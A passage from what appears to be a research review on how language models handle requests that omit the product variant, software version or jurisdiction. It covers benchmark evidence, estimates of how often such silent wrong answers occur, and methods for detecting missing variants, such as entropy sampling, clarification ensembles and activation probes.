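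Hu and colleagues' method, RPTune, trains a small model to rank the catalogue for each request. It keeps the top quarter and places the best matches last, closest to where the language model begins its reply. This raised accuracy for all nine language models tested, by 13.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 62.6%.

The researchers analysed the errors of only one model, the small Gemma 4 E4B, after training it for this task. It chose the reference variant in 31.0% of trials. Choosing the wrong variant of the right product accounted for 8.1% of its errors, or about 5.6% of all trials. At Package Free, a shop for low-waste household goods that sells most of its products in several pack sizes, this mistake accounted for 27.2% of errors, or about 15% of trials. In most of its other errors, the model chose a different product that matched much of the request.

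One customer wanted plastic-free laundry detergent for newborn twins, enough for at least 100 loads and under $20. The shop sells a 100-load pack for $16.99 and a 140-load pack for $19.99, and both meet these conditions. The reference answer is the larger pack, because the customer mentioned washing a lot of clothes, but the model chose the smaller one in 8 of 10 trials. The model's explanation mentioned "the 100 Load variant", so a shopper who read it would know which pack it meant.

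This is very different from silently giving firmware instructions for the wrong router, and the 8.1% is not a rate of harmful errors. Four other language models judged a sample of 154 requests and found at least two acceptable variants for 44.8% of them. Hu and colleagues had also kept only requests on which repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro partly disagreed, which removed those with an obvious answer. On 100 easier requests for a cosmetics shop, the trained Gemma model chose the reference variant 87.8% of the time, against 49.3% on the shop's main set.

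### Identifying the product in a support request

When someone asks for technical support, the assistant has to work out which variant of a product they own. Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2025), in *On Assigning Product and Software Codes to Customer Service Requests*, tested whether language models could do this for the networking equipment maker Cisco, which handles one to two million service requests a year. When Cisco's engineers close a request, they record the exact product and software version by choosing from long lists, and they make mistakes. Device logs that give this information precisely are available for only about 10% of requests.

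The researchers gave models the emails and notes from each request, along with a list of possible products or versions. GPT-4o identified the product correctly in 78% of cases and the software version in 97%. Only 55 requests had a reference label for the product and 30 for the software, so both figures are rough. Without the list, GPT-4o identified only 31% of the products, because the codes are internal to Cisco, and customers and engineers abbreviate them. In one request, the product appeared in the notes only as "C9300" or "9300", but the correct label was C9300-48U.

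The scoring accepted a product code if more than 70% of it matched the reference, because Cisco's experts thought it useful to identify even the product group. Under that rule, AIR-AP2802I-S-K9 and AIR-AP2802I-Z-K9, two access points whose codes differ by one letter, count as the same product. The 78% therefore probably overstates how often the model found the exact variant. For software, the numbers had to match exactly, but the letters could differ slightly.

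For some requests, the right label was "none", for instance because the problem was generic or involved another company's product. When the prompt didn't mention this option, GPT-4o was right in only 20% of these cases and named a product in most of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was never right. Requiring a single answer had a similar effect in Wang and Suresh's audit.

Allowing "none" as an answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20% to 75% on requests without a product but lowered it from 91% to 72% on requests with one. The trade-off was better for software versions, where accuracy rose from 7% to 100% on requests without a version and fell from 100% to 93% on requests with one. Each task had fewer than 20 "none" cases, so these percentages could change considerably in a larger sample. The results still suggest that developers should explicitly allow a support system to leave the variant blank,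 and check how often it does so unnecessarily.

### Repair advice and product manuals

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Experienced technicians wrote the reference solutions. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but every model made substantial errors, especially on phone repair. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from the same family, scored the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.4.

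Some errors involve advice that is too general for the device. In data recovery, GPT-5.4 didn't distinguish enough between types of storage, such as solid-state drives and memory cards. Models also gave generic advice when a user asked how to diagnose a Face ID failure on an iPhone 12 mini. Asking which phone it was would not have helped, because the user had already said. The researchers think such failures may partly reflect Apple's control over repair information.

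The main analysis doesn't count how often a language model gave instructions for the wrong device, and the benchmark isn't well suited to measuring it. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the right repair can depend on the exact device model and that many of the questions are incomplete. The technicians wrote the most reasonable solution they could from the available text. If a technician and a language model both assume the most common version of a laptop, the answer scores well even if the person asking owns a different one. Each language model also gave only one reply, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether asking for the device's model number would have led to better advice.

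Datasets built from product manuals tend not to test whether a system answers for the right model. For *MPMQA*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected 209 manuals from 27 electronics brands and wrote 22,021 questions and answers about them. They kept only the longest manual for each product series to make the collection more varied, which removed the near-copies that a company's own support system would have to search. Each question also comes with its manual, so a system never has to work out which product the user owns. The two earlier datasets they compare with *MPMQA* contain one manual each.

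The marking scheme in *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of an assistant that answers questions from a product manual, also has no category for answers about the wrong product model. Evaluators could mark an answer as incomplete, or as a hallucination if it contained information that wasn't in the manual, but their instructions were to judge the answers, not the questions. They would therefore not flag a vague question that fits several products.

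### Hardware revisions

There seems to be no published test of whether language models confuse hardware revisions of the same device, and it is unknown how often an assistant recommends the wrong firmware. The evidence that revisions matter comes from manufacturers and projects such as OpenWrt.

The closest work is in embedded programming, or writing software for the small computers inside devices. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 126 tasks with simple components such as lights, buttons and motors, and checked the results in a circuit simulator. In one set of tasks, the model had to adapt a working design for an Arduino board to a different board. The best success rate was 73.8% for the Raspberry Pi Pico but 29.4% for the ESP32.

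These boards have different processors, and the models had to program them in different languages or frameworks, so they are separate products rather than revisions of one product. The task description names the board and lists the connections, so the benchmark tests whether a model can write code for a board it has been told about, as most of the software benchmarks do with library versions. It doesn't show which board, let alone which revision, a model would assume if the user didn't specify one.

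A direct test would not be hard to build. OpenWrt lists the hardware versions of many routers and the firmware each one needs. Researchers could ask models which firmware file to install on an "Archer C7" without giving the hardware version, then record which version each answer fits and whether the answer names that version.

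## How common the failure is in real use

The tests described so far show which version, country or guideline a model tends to assume, mostly on prompts that researchers wrote or selected. There seems to be no published measurement of how often a person using an assistant gets an unlabelled answer for the wrong variant. That rate is the product of four shares, which match the four conditions for silent variant confusion:

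rate = unnamed × material × mismatched × silent

- *Unnamed* is the share of all requests that fit several variants and name none of them.
- *Material* is the share of unnamed requests for which the variants' correct answers differ materially.
- *Mismatched* is the share of those requests for which the model answers for a variant the user did not mean.
- *Silent* is the share of mismatched replies that don't say which variant they fit.

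Researchers have estimated how often programmers leave out the version, model or jurisdiction when they chat with AI assistants. For other requests, the nearest figures for how often this detail is missing, and how often it would change the answer, come from benchmark questions. Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants answer real requests for the wrong version, model or jurisdiction, and the figures for how often they don't say which one they assumed come from constructed prompts.

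### Requests that leave the variant out

*The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations* (Raj and Costa, 2024) examined chats that developers had linked to on GitHub by October 2023. In 486 of them, the code used an external library. Only 47 of these mentioned a version number, and the user was the first to mention it in 39, or 8% of the 486. The search looked for formal version numbers such as 4.17.21, so it probably missed casual mentions such as "React 18". The developers also chose which chats to share, so they may not be typical, and today's coding agents can often read the version from the project's files.

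Outside software, most published figures describe underspecification in general. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small language model to classify 3,824 questions from four common benchmarks. It labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two benchmarks in between. Its labels matched existing ones only 71% of the time, and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked, so its mistakes could account for much of the 15.9% figure.

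Older estimates come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and over half of the questions in their development and test sets had more than one. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 or 16 November 2001, depending on whether the London premiere counts. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimates that about 16.5% of questions in the same collection have answers that depend on when or where someone asks.

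Estimates for chatbot queries vary just as widely. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 500 short questions that people had asked ChatGPT. It classified more than 75% as underspecified, meaning they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. Malaviya and colleagues found essential information missing in only 18% of the queries they studied, most of which came from a chatbot comparison site.

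These figures are high partly because underspecification covers much more than a missing variant. Huang and colleagues distinguish four types:

| What is undetermined | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary component | "What's the capital?" |
| A word or name | "The Giants", which could be a football or a baseball team |
| The perspective or level of detail | Whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily |
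| The standard or preference | The "best" smartwatches |

A missing country or version belongs to the first type, and some variants that share a name belong to the second. The paper doesn't report how many benchmark questions belong to each type. The classifier flagged one FRAMES question because the cause of death of Franz Liszt's father is contested, which no further detail from the user would settle. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions from Min and colleagues, the most common problem (39%) was that the question didn't specify which event it meant, such as a television couple's informal or legal wedding. Only 13% depended on time.

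Benchmark questions are also a poor sample of real requests. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, which are supposed to have one answer. Natural Questions uses real searches, but its answers come from Wikipedia, where people don't look for things like firmware instructions. Benchmark questions also usually come without context, whereas Raj and Costa found that developers often pasted in a configuration file listing their library versions. Benchmarks may therefore overestimate how much users leave out.

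Benchmarks probably understate how common the failure is for questions about laws and public services. According to Zhang and Choi, annotators often reject questions that depend on a place because they can't agree on which place to assume, so benchmarks contain too few of these questions.

### Whether the answers differ

To make up for that shortage, Zhang and Choi removed the place names from questions that had them. Annotators judged that the answer depended on the place in about 43% of the edited questions. One example is when states were last created, which was 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. The 43% figure is the closest available estimate of the material share, but it may be too high for ordinary requests. The original users had named a place, perhaps because they knew it mattered, and a different answer to a trivia question may not change what anyone should do or believe.

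In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report. Two medical examples show how much the effect can vary. When they removed "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about treating bleeding with tranexamic acid, the report shifted towards bleeding from the lungs and covered only 42% of what the original question required, down from 83%. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the report still covered everything the original question required.

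Wen and colleagues also studied how three junior researchers reworded their own questions after unsatisfactory answers. Of 203 reworded questions, 176 added information, and 45% of those 176 narrowed the scope, for example to a time, place or population. Missing scope was therefore common in questions whose first answers were unsatisfactory. The study can't be used to estimate how often answers are unsatisfactory, because the participants shared only the questions that needed rewording. It also misses answers that looked satisfactory but were wrong for the user's situation.

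### American answers to real questions

*WildSEEK*, from August 2026, comes closest to measuring the failure on real queries, though only for answers that default to the United States. Its queries come from four collections of chats dating from 2023 to 2025. WildChat contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains a million conversations, and ShareGPT has about 90,700 collected through a browser extension. The fourth has 6,482 prompts that about 1,000 survey participants donated.

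The researchers kept English requests for information and used GPT-4.1 mini to select those on sensitive subjects, such as health, money, law and religion. People then checked and labelled the selected queries, leaving 3,077. In the full collections, about 40% of users' messages sought information, and 37% of those concerned sensitive subjects, so the test represents roughly 15% of messages. It excludes requests to write code.

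Three models answered the queries with and without web search, and GPT-5.4 mini judged the replies. The judge first checked whether the query explicitly indicated the user's country, for example by mentioning a US state, an American tax form or the NHS. If it didn't, the judge looked for American defaults in the reply, such as treating the IRS or the FDA as the main authority, treating at-will employment as a general rule, or stating that bank deposits are insured up to $250,000. A reply failed only if it presented such details as universal.

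The table shows the percentage of replies that failed. Factual queries have answers that can be checked against a single source, and analytical queries need comparison, judgement or advice.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

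Across the three models, the failure rate was 9.13% without search and 13.13% with it. The paper also gives an "average" of 9.29%, which is the simple mean of the no-search rates for factual queries (9.91%) and analytical queries (8.66%). Weighting those rates by the number of queries of each type gives 9.13%.

The paper reports that search had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude, but its statistical test could detect only reductions. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with search, far too large a change to be chance with about 3,000 queries. Search may have raised the rate because English-language searches return many American pages, though the study didn't test that explanation.

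The main text also gives the wrong accuracy figures for the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. It reports a precision of 0.87 (the share of replies flagged by the judge that people also flagged) and a recall of 0.75 (the share of replies flagged by people that the judge also flagged), but the appendix lists those figures for a different judge, Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4 mini had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84 across all the kinds of failure in the paper. For American defaults alone, its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.82, based on only 31 replies.

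The two human annotators often disagreed about American defaults too. Even after discussion, their agreement was 0.40, compared with at least 0.79 for every other kind of failure they labelled, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the paper's examples shows why the label is hard to apply. When asked for the easiest way to make the most money, a model suggested Craigslist and DoorDash, among other things. A reader in Germany could ignore those suggestions without losing much, so it isn't clear that the difference is material.

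The scoring doesn't take the user's location into account, and an American default is an error only for someone outside the US. If 60% of the people who received such replies lived elsewhere, the rate of such errors would be about 5.5% of queries rather than 9.13%. If 20% did, it would be 1.8%. The scoring also misses other silent defaults, such as British rules given to an Australian or Californian rules given to a Texan.

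### Wrong guesses and silent replies

The studies by Wang and Suresh and by Wang and colleagues don't show how often a model's choice was wrong for the user, because they recorded what models chose but not what users needed. The chats that Raj and Costa studied contain some evidence of wrong guesses in real use. In ten conversations, the developer was trying to resolve an incompatibility between library versions, and ChatGPT's answers had caused the problem in nine of them. Those nine are about 2% of the 486 conversations. The count excludes problems that developers didn't notice or solved elsewhere, and some of the nine may have had a cause other than ChatGPT assuming the wrong version.

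Wen and colleagues constructed prompts by removing the scope from benchmark questions, then checked whether three research agents noticed that it was missing. Depending on the agent and the benchmark, 57% to 97% of replies gave no sign that the agent had noticed. The agents asked for clarification in less than 2% of cases, and in the remaining replies they stated an assumption. These figures cover all replies, not just those that guessed wrong. They may also overstate how often the scope goes unstated, because readers can still tell which country a report covers if it mentions "US hospitals" without remarking on the gap in the question.

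### How one share changes the overall rate

The published figures can't be multiplied together to get a meaningful rate because they come from different people asking different things, but invented numbers can show how the overall rate behaves. Suppose 60% of requests don't name the version, model or jurisdiction, and the answer to 20% of those differs materially depending on which one the user means. If the assistant guesses wrong on 30% of that group and doesn't disclose its assumption in 80% of the wrong guesses, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 2.9% of all requests. Each row of the table after the first changes one share and keeps the rest.

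| Invented case | Share changed | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 2.9% |
| Half of the users who left out the variant now name it | Unnamed, 60% to 30% | 1.4% |
| The assistant handles mostly tax questions | Material, 20% to 70% | 10.1% |
| Most users live outside the default country | Mismatched, 30% to 80% | 7.7% |
| The model nearly always names its variant | Silent, 80% to 10% | 0.4% |

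In practice, changing one share can change another. If the users who start naming their version are mainly those with unusual versions, the users who still don't name theirs are more likely to have the default. The mismatched share then falls too, and the overall rate drops by more than half.

### What a provider would need to measure

A company that runs an assistant could estimate the rate from a random sample of its own conversations. For each request, it would need:

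1. Everything the model received, including earlier messages, attached files and stored facts about the user.
2. The correct answer for each plausible variant. For code, a program can run the answer against several library versions, but law and medicine need experts.
3. The variant the user meant.
4. The full reply, with a label showing whether it names its variant.

The hardest fact to obtain is which version, model or jurisdiction the user meant. An account's country is only a clue, because someone in Toronto may be asking about a parent's pension in India. Complaints and corrections reveal only the failures that users notice. The provider could ask users after the reply which one they meant.

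The provider would need to contact only the users whose requests leave out a variant that matters, which is 120 of every 1,000 requests under the invented starting shares. If they all replied, it would find about 29 silent errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 2% and 4% of all requests. However, many would not reply, and those who had noticed a problem might be more likely to.

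## Detecting that the variant is missing

An assistant needs some way to detect that a request leaves the variant open before it can ask which one the user means or say which one its answer assumes. The language models in VersionRAG rarely failed to notice when a question named no version, but it is harder to tell whether the missing version would change the answer. Models can often spot ambiguity when asked to look for it, but they rarely ask about it in ordinary replies.

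### The gap between recognising and asking

Su and Cardie tested whether ten models could recognise ambiguous questions and whether they asked for clarification when answering them. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the annotated collection of Google searches, and annotators had labelled 575 of these ambiguous. When judging whether each question was ambiguous, nine models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 flagged only 15%. When answering the questions, the models asked for clarification in 0.2% to 4.9% of their replies to the ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but slightly more about unambiguous questions (5.4%) than ambiguous ones (4.9%). With retrieved Wikipedia passages in the input, no model asked about more than 2.4% of the ambiguous questions.

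The test may exaggerate the gap. The prompt included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages questions. The scoring also had no category for stated assumptions, so a reply that opened with "In the 1999 film" counted as a plain answer. The results show that these models rarely asked questions, but not how often they left their assumptions unstated.

Su and Cardie suggest that training causes the gap, because human raters reward direct answers, which teaches models not to reveal doubts. They did not test this hypothesis by comparing models before and after such training, or by training one with different rewards. It fits Malaviya and colleagues' finding that evaluators who don't know the user's situation can't mark down an answer for assuming the wrong one.

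The ten models are all from 2025 or earlier. Newer models ask more often in some settings, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous programming tasks with a known number of points to clear up. Nearly all the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the tasks needed, and extended reasoning did not make them ask more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran each model as an agent through 100 sessions of workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

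A model can ask more questions without being better at detecting what is missing. When *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks, a judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

How often a model asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that manages an agent's input and tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses. They made each task's goal, context or restrictions ambiguous, or left them out. On average, the agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth.

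One of their results resembles the problem of a missing variant. Agents completed only 13.8% of tasks when the instructions left out the goal, so the gap was obvious. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions (77.0%), but followed the restriction in only 4.7% of runs. A missing version number can have the same effect, because the model can still finish the answer without it.

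### Asking a model to judge the request

The simplest detector is a prompt that asks a model whether the request is ambiguous or lacks something. The recognition rates above are less impressive than they look because models also flag many unambiguous questions. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but also 51.8% of the unambiguous ones. Among the nine models that recognised most of the ambiguous questions, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 68% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4 had the lowest rate overall, at 6%, because it seldom flagged anything.

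Such a rate would be a serious problem in an ordinary assistant, where most requests don't need a flag. Under the invented shares from the previous section, 120 of every 1,000 requests leave out a variant that matters. A detector with GPT-4.1's rates would correctly flag about 91 of those and wrongly flag about 456 of the other 880, so only about one flag in six would be right.

Some of the questions counted as false alarms may really be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues, who built the classifier behind the estimates for benchmark questions, left AmbigQA out of their main labelled set because its annotators had applied inconsistent standards of ambiguity. But Su and Cardie also tested 2,460 rewritten questions, each with the missing detail added. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of them ambiguous, and GPT-4o 65%. Disputed labels are less likely to explain these results, since annotators had written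 the questions specifically to remove the ambiguity.

Larger models are not always better at detecting that the variant is missing. Huang and colleagues chose their classifier from ten open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the best was Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest.

Retrieved text can make a detector less sensitive. With Wikipedia passages in the input, GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell from 62% to 36%, but the share of ambiguous questions it recognised also fell, from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. For the same reason, a support assistant that has retrieved the manual for one hardware revision could fail to notice the other revisions.

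Programming tasks give similar results. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the Orchid benchmark from 1,304 Python tasks. They wrote four ambiguous versions of each task's requirement, one of which ("vagueness") leaves out a necessary detail, and asked five models whether each requirement was ambiguous. Precision, the share of requirements flagged as ambiguous that actually were, was around 50% for most models. A model that flagged every requirement would also get 50%, given equal numbers of clear and ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 nearly did flag every requirement. Its figures for ambiguous words imply that it flagged about 94% of the clear ones.

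After detecting that a request is ambiguous, an assistant also has to identify what is missing, such as the hardware revision, so that it can ask for it. GPT-4 recognised 80% of the vague requirements in one of Orchid's two hand-checked sets as ambiguous, but it gave plausible interpretations for only 21%. In more than half of the cases it recognised, it couldn't identify what was unclear.

These prompts cover every kind of ambiguity. A prompt limited to whether the answer depends on the software version, device revision or country might produce fewer false alarms, but none of these studies tested one.

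### Sampling several answers

Instead of asking for a verdict, a developer can have the model answer the same request several times and see whether the answers assume different variants. *Entropy* measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that assume a given variant, and the sum runs over all the variants that appear. Suppose a request names no version, and six of eight answers assume version 2 while two assume version 1. The entropy is

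H = −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

If the eight answers split evenly between two versions, the entropy is 1 bit. If all eight assume version 2, the entropy is zero, even though the request is just as ambiguous. The test therefore fails when the model has a firm default, which is also when a silent wrong answer is most predictable. A model that assumes version 2 with 95% probability will do so in all eight samples about 66% of the time, and a few more samples won't necessarily help. Firm defaults are common, as the earlier experiment with shortened Python tasks showed.

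Entropy can also be high when the request is clear, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. Ambiguity can also be mistaken for error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an error predictor that treated varied answers as a sign of a mistake and so gave one ambiguous question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer, though the answers may have varied because the question had several correct ones.

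Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to separate ambiguity from ignorance by sampling what users might mean rather than what the model would answer. Their method, Intent-Sim, has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. The model plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
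4. The method computes the entropy of the groups.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model generated a clarifying question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated users, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, a split with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Calculating this doesn't require the correct number of awards or nominations.

Intent-Sim can still miss a firm default if every simulated user names the same version. It also depends on the clarifying question. If the model asks which operating system the user has, the entropy won't reflect uncertainty about the library version. Entropy can also be high when the version doesn't matter, because Intent-Sim measures whether users could mean different things, not whether the answer would change. For a question about how many Ethernet ports an Archer C7 has, simulated owners might name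 all five revisions, even though each has the same number of ports.

Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim with GPT-3 and Llama 2 models on questions, translations and sentence pairs. They measured how well it identified inputs where clarification would improve the result, using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63. It had the best score in four of the six combinations of task and model, but by small margins. Zhang and Choi partly blame the sample size, since ten replies often produce the same split for different inputs. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) points out that clarification can make conversations long and frustrating, so even a better detector might not improve them.

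### Comparing the answers for each variant

A more direct approach is to list the variants, get an answer for each and check whether the answers differ. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a score. One model writes possible clarifications of the request, such as "'This country' refers to the US". Another answers the request several times with each clarification attached. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

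uncertainty from the request = entropy of all answers pooled − average entropy of the answers within each clarification

The subtraction removes the variation that remains once the request is clear, which mostly comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The table applies the formula to an invented library with two equally likely versions, where some functions changed names in version 2.

| Case | Answers for version 1 | Answers for version 2 | Pooled entropy | Average within versions | Result |
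|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The versions differ and the model knows both | Always the old name | Always the new name | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The model is guessing | Half old, half new | Half old, half new | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The function kept its old name | Always the old name | Always the old name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The versions differ but the model ignores the version | Always the old name | Always the old name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

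In the first case, the method finds a difference that sampling would miss if the model always assumed version 2. In the third, it correctly shows that the version doesn't matter. But the fourth case looks identical to the third, so the method fails when a model gives its default answer whichever version the prompt names. This could easily happen with medical guidelines, since the models that Bazerbachi and colleagues tested often failed to follow a non-American guideline even when told to use it. If a model recommends the American scan for every country, the comparison finds no difference.

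The method also needs a complete list of clarifications. On 200 AmbigQA questions, Hou and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with those written by AmbigQA's annotators. Many of the ambiguities become apparent only after checking Wikipedia.

A developer often doesn't need a model to list the variants. Package indexes list the releases of a library, OpenWrt lists router revisions, and a shop has its own catalogue. An external list can also include versions released after the model's training, although the model would need their documentation to answer for them. The main drawback is the number of answers the model has to generate. Ten answers for each of five router revisions means 50 answers before the assistant replies.

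In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) retested several detectors and added their own, ShaQ. The table compares AUROC scores from both papers. AmbiEnt is a set of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other.

| Detector | AmbigQA (Hou and colleagues) | AmbigQA (Lee and colleagues) | AmbiEnt (Lee and colleagues) |
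|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model how ambiguous the input is | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Compare answers across model-written clarifications | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Compare answers across annotators' clarifications | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| ShaQ | not tested | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Hou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, while Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 for AmbigQA and GPT-5.4 mini for AmbiEnt. The lower scores in the retest suggest that the comparison method depends heavily on the models and prompts used. ShaQ also lost its advantage when Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to answer the AmbigQA questions and group the answers, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.65 for Hou and colleagues' method.

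ShaQ does estimate how much each ambiguous phrase contributes, which the other scores do not. It finds the phrases that could mean several things, generates possible meanings for each, and has a model answer under every combination. It then measures how much the entropy falls when a phrase is clarified, and averages this over the possible orders of clarifying the phrases. That average is the phrase's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

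The same calculation could help with replies that rely on many assumptions. Suppose the right command depends on the library version and, in version 2 only, on whether the user has Linux or Windows. If all four combinations are equally likely, there are three possible answers, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The version has a Shapley value of 1 bit and the operating system 0.5 bits, so a short reply should name the version first. Entropy doesn't measure harm, so a developer would still have to judge the consequences of each wrong guess.

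ShaQ looks for ambiguous phrases in the request, so adapting it to missing variants may take some work. In "How do I switch off the bias terms?", no phrase stands for the PyTorch version. The method would have to detect missing information as well as ambiguous phrases.

### Reading signals inside the model

The methods described so far use a model's output. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa looked for a pattern in these activations that corresponds to an ambiguous request (*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

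They used pairs of questions that were identical except for one detail, such as "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question without "2006". For 64 pairs, they recorded the activations at the last token of each question, averaged them separately for the ambiguous and clear questions, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space.

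Adding this direction to the activations in some middle layers made Qwen3-4B withhold an answer or ask for details more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often. One test question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The model normally confidently answered 1940, but with the direction added it replied, "Please specify which bill you are referring to."

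This shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that it can detect ambiguity. Adding it made the model hold back on clear questions too. A detector needs ambiguous and clear requests to produce distinguishable activations, and they mostly didn't. Itai and colleagues measured the ratio of the gap between the two groups' averages to the spread within each group. In the middle layers, this ratio rose to 2.65 for harmful versus harmless requests and to 1.15 for questions about invented versus real things, but it showed no notable rise for ambiguous versus clear questions. They suggest that a single missing qualifier changes the text too little to stand out.

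According to Itai and colleagues' summary, an earlier and more hopeful paper, *Sparse neurons carry strong signals of question ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), trained simple classifiers on activations and found that a very small number of neurons indicate whether a question is ambiguous. The results may be compatible, since a ratio computed over all activations could hide a signal in a few of them. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Only someone with access to a model's weights can use such signals, so outside auditors of most commercial assistants cannot.

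### Comparing programs written from the same request

When sampled answers are code, a computer can run them to check whether they differ in behavior and not just in wording. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs for each Orchid requirement and ran them all on the same tests. Two programs conflict if one passes a test that the other fails. The conflict rate is the share of pairs that conflict, so if four of the five programs behave alike and one differs, four of the ten pairs conflict and the rate is 40%.

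The table shows average conflict rates on the tasks that Orchid took from HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

| Model | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |

Ambiguous requirements raised the rate of conflicts for every model, but clear ones also produced conflicts because some programs contain bugs. On harder tasks from another benchmark, CodeLlama's programs conflicted slightly more when the requirement was clear (50.1% against 47.6%). Yang and colleagues attribute this to how few of its programs worked at all. A conflict is therefore a reason to check the request, but it doesn't prove that the request is unclear.

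Agreement also doesn't prove that the request is clear. One of Orchid's vague requirements is to return "the product of the digits" of a number, whereas the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. For 3526, the original answer is 15 and the product of all the digits is 180. Five programs could easily all return 180 and so agree on the wrong answer. The scoring can also miss disagreements, because it doesn't count two programs as conflicting if they fail the same tests in different ways.

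A developer can find out whether code depends on a library's version by running it against several versions. Code that contains `bias=False` works on PyTorch 2.1 and fails on 2.0, which reveals the dependence without relying on what the model knows. Comparing several programs with one another won't reveal it if they all assume PyTorch 2.1 and the computer has 2.1 installed, because they will agree. Running code against several versions doesn't catch a program that runs identically on all of them but misses a better function that only newer ones have.

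### Designing a matched test

An auditor who wants to know how an assistant handles missing variants can combine parts of these studies. The core is a set of prompts that differ only in whether they name the variant. For the Archer C7, one group could look like this:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Which OpenWrt file do I install on my Archer C7 v1? | Whether the assistant knows the answer for v1 |
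| Which OpenWrt file do I install on my Archer C7 v2? | Whether it knows the answer for v2 |
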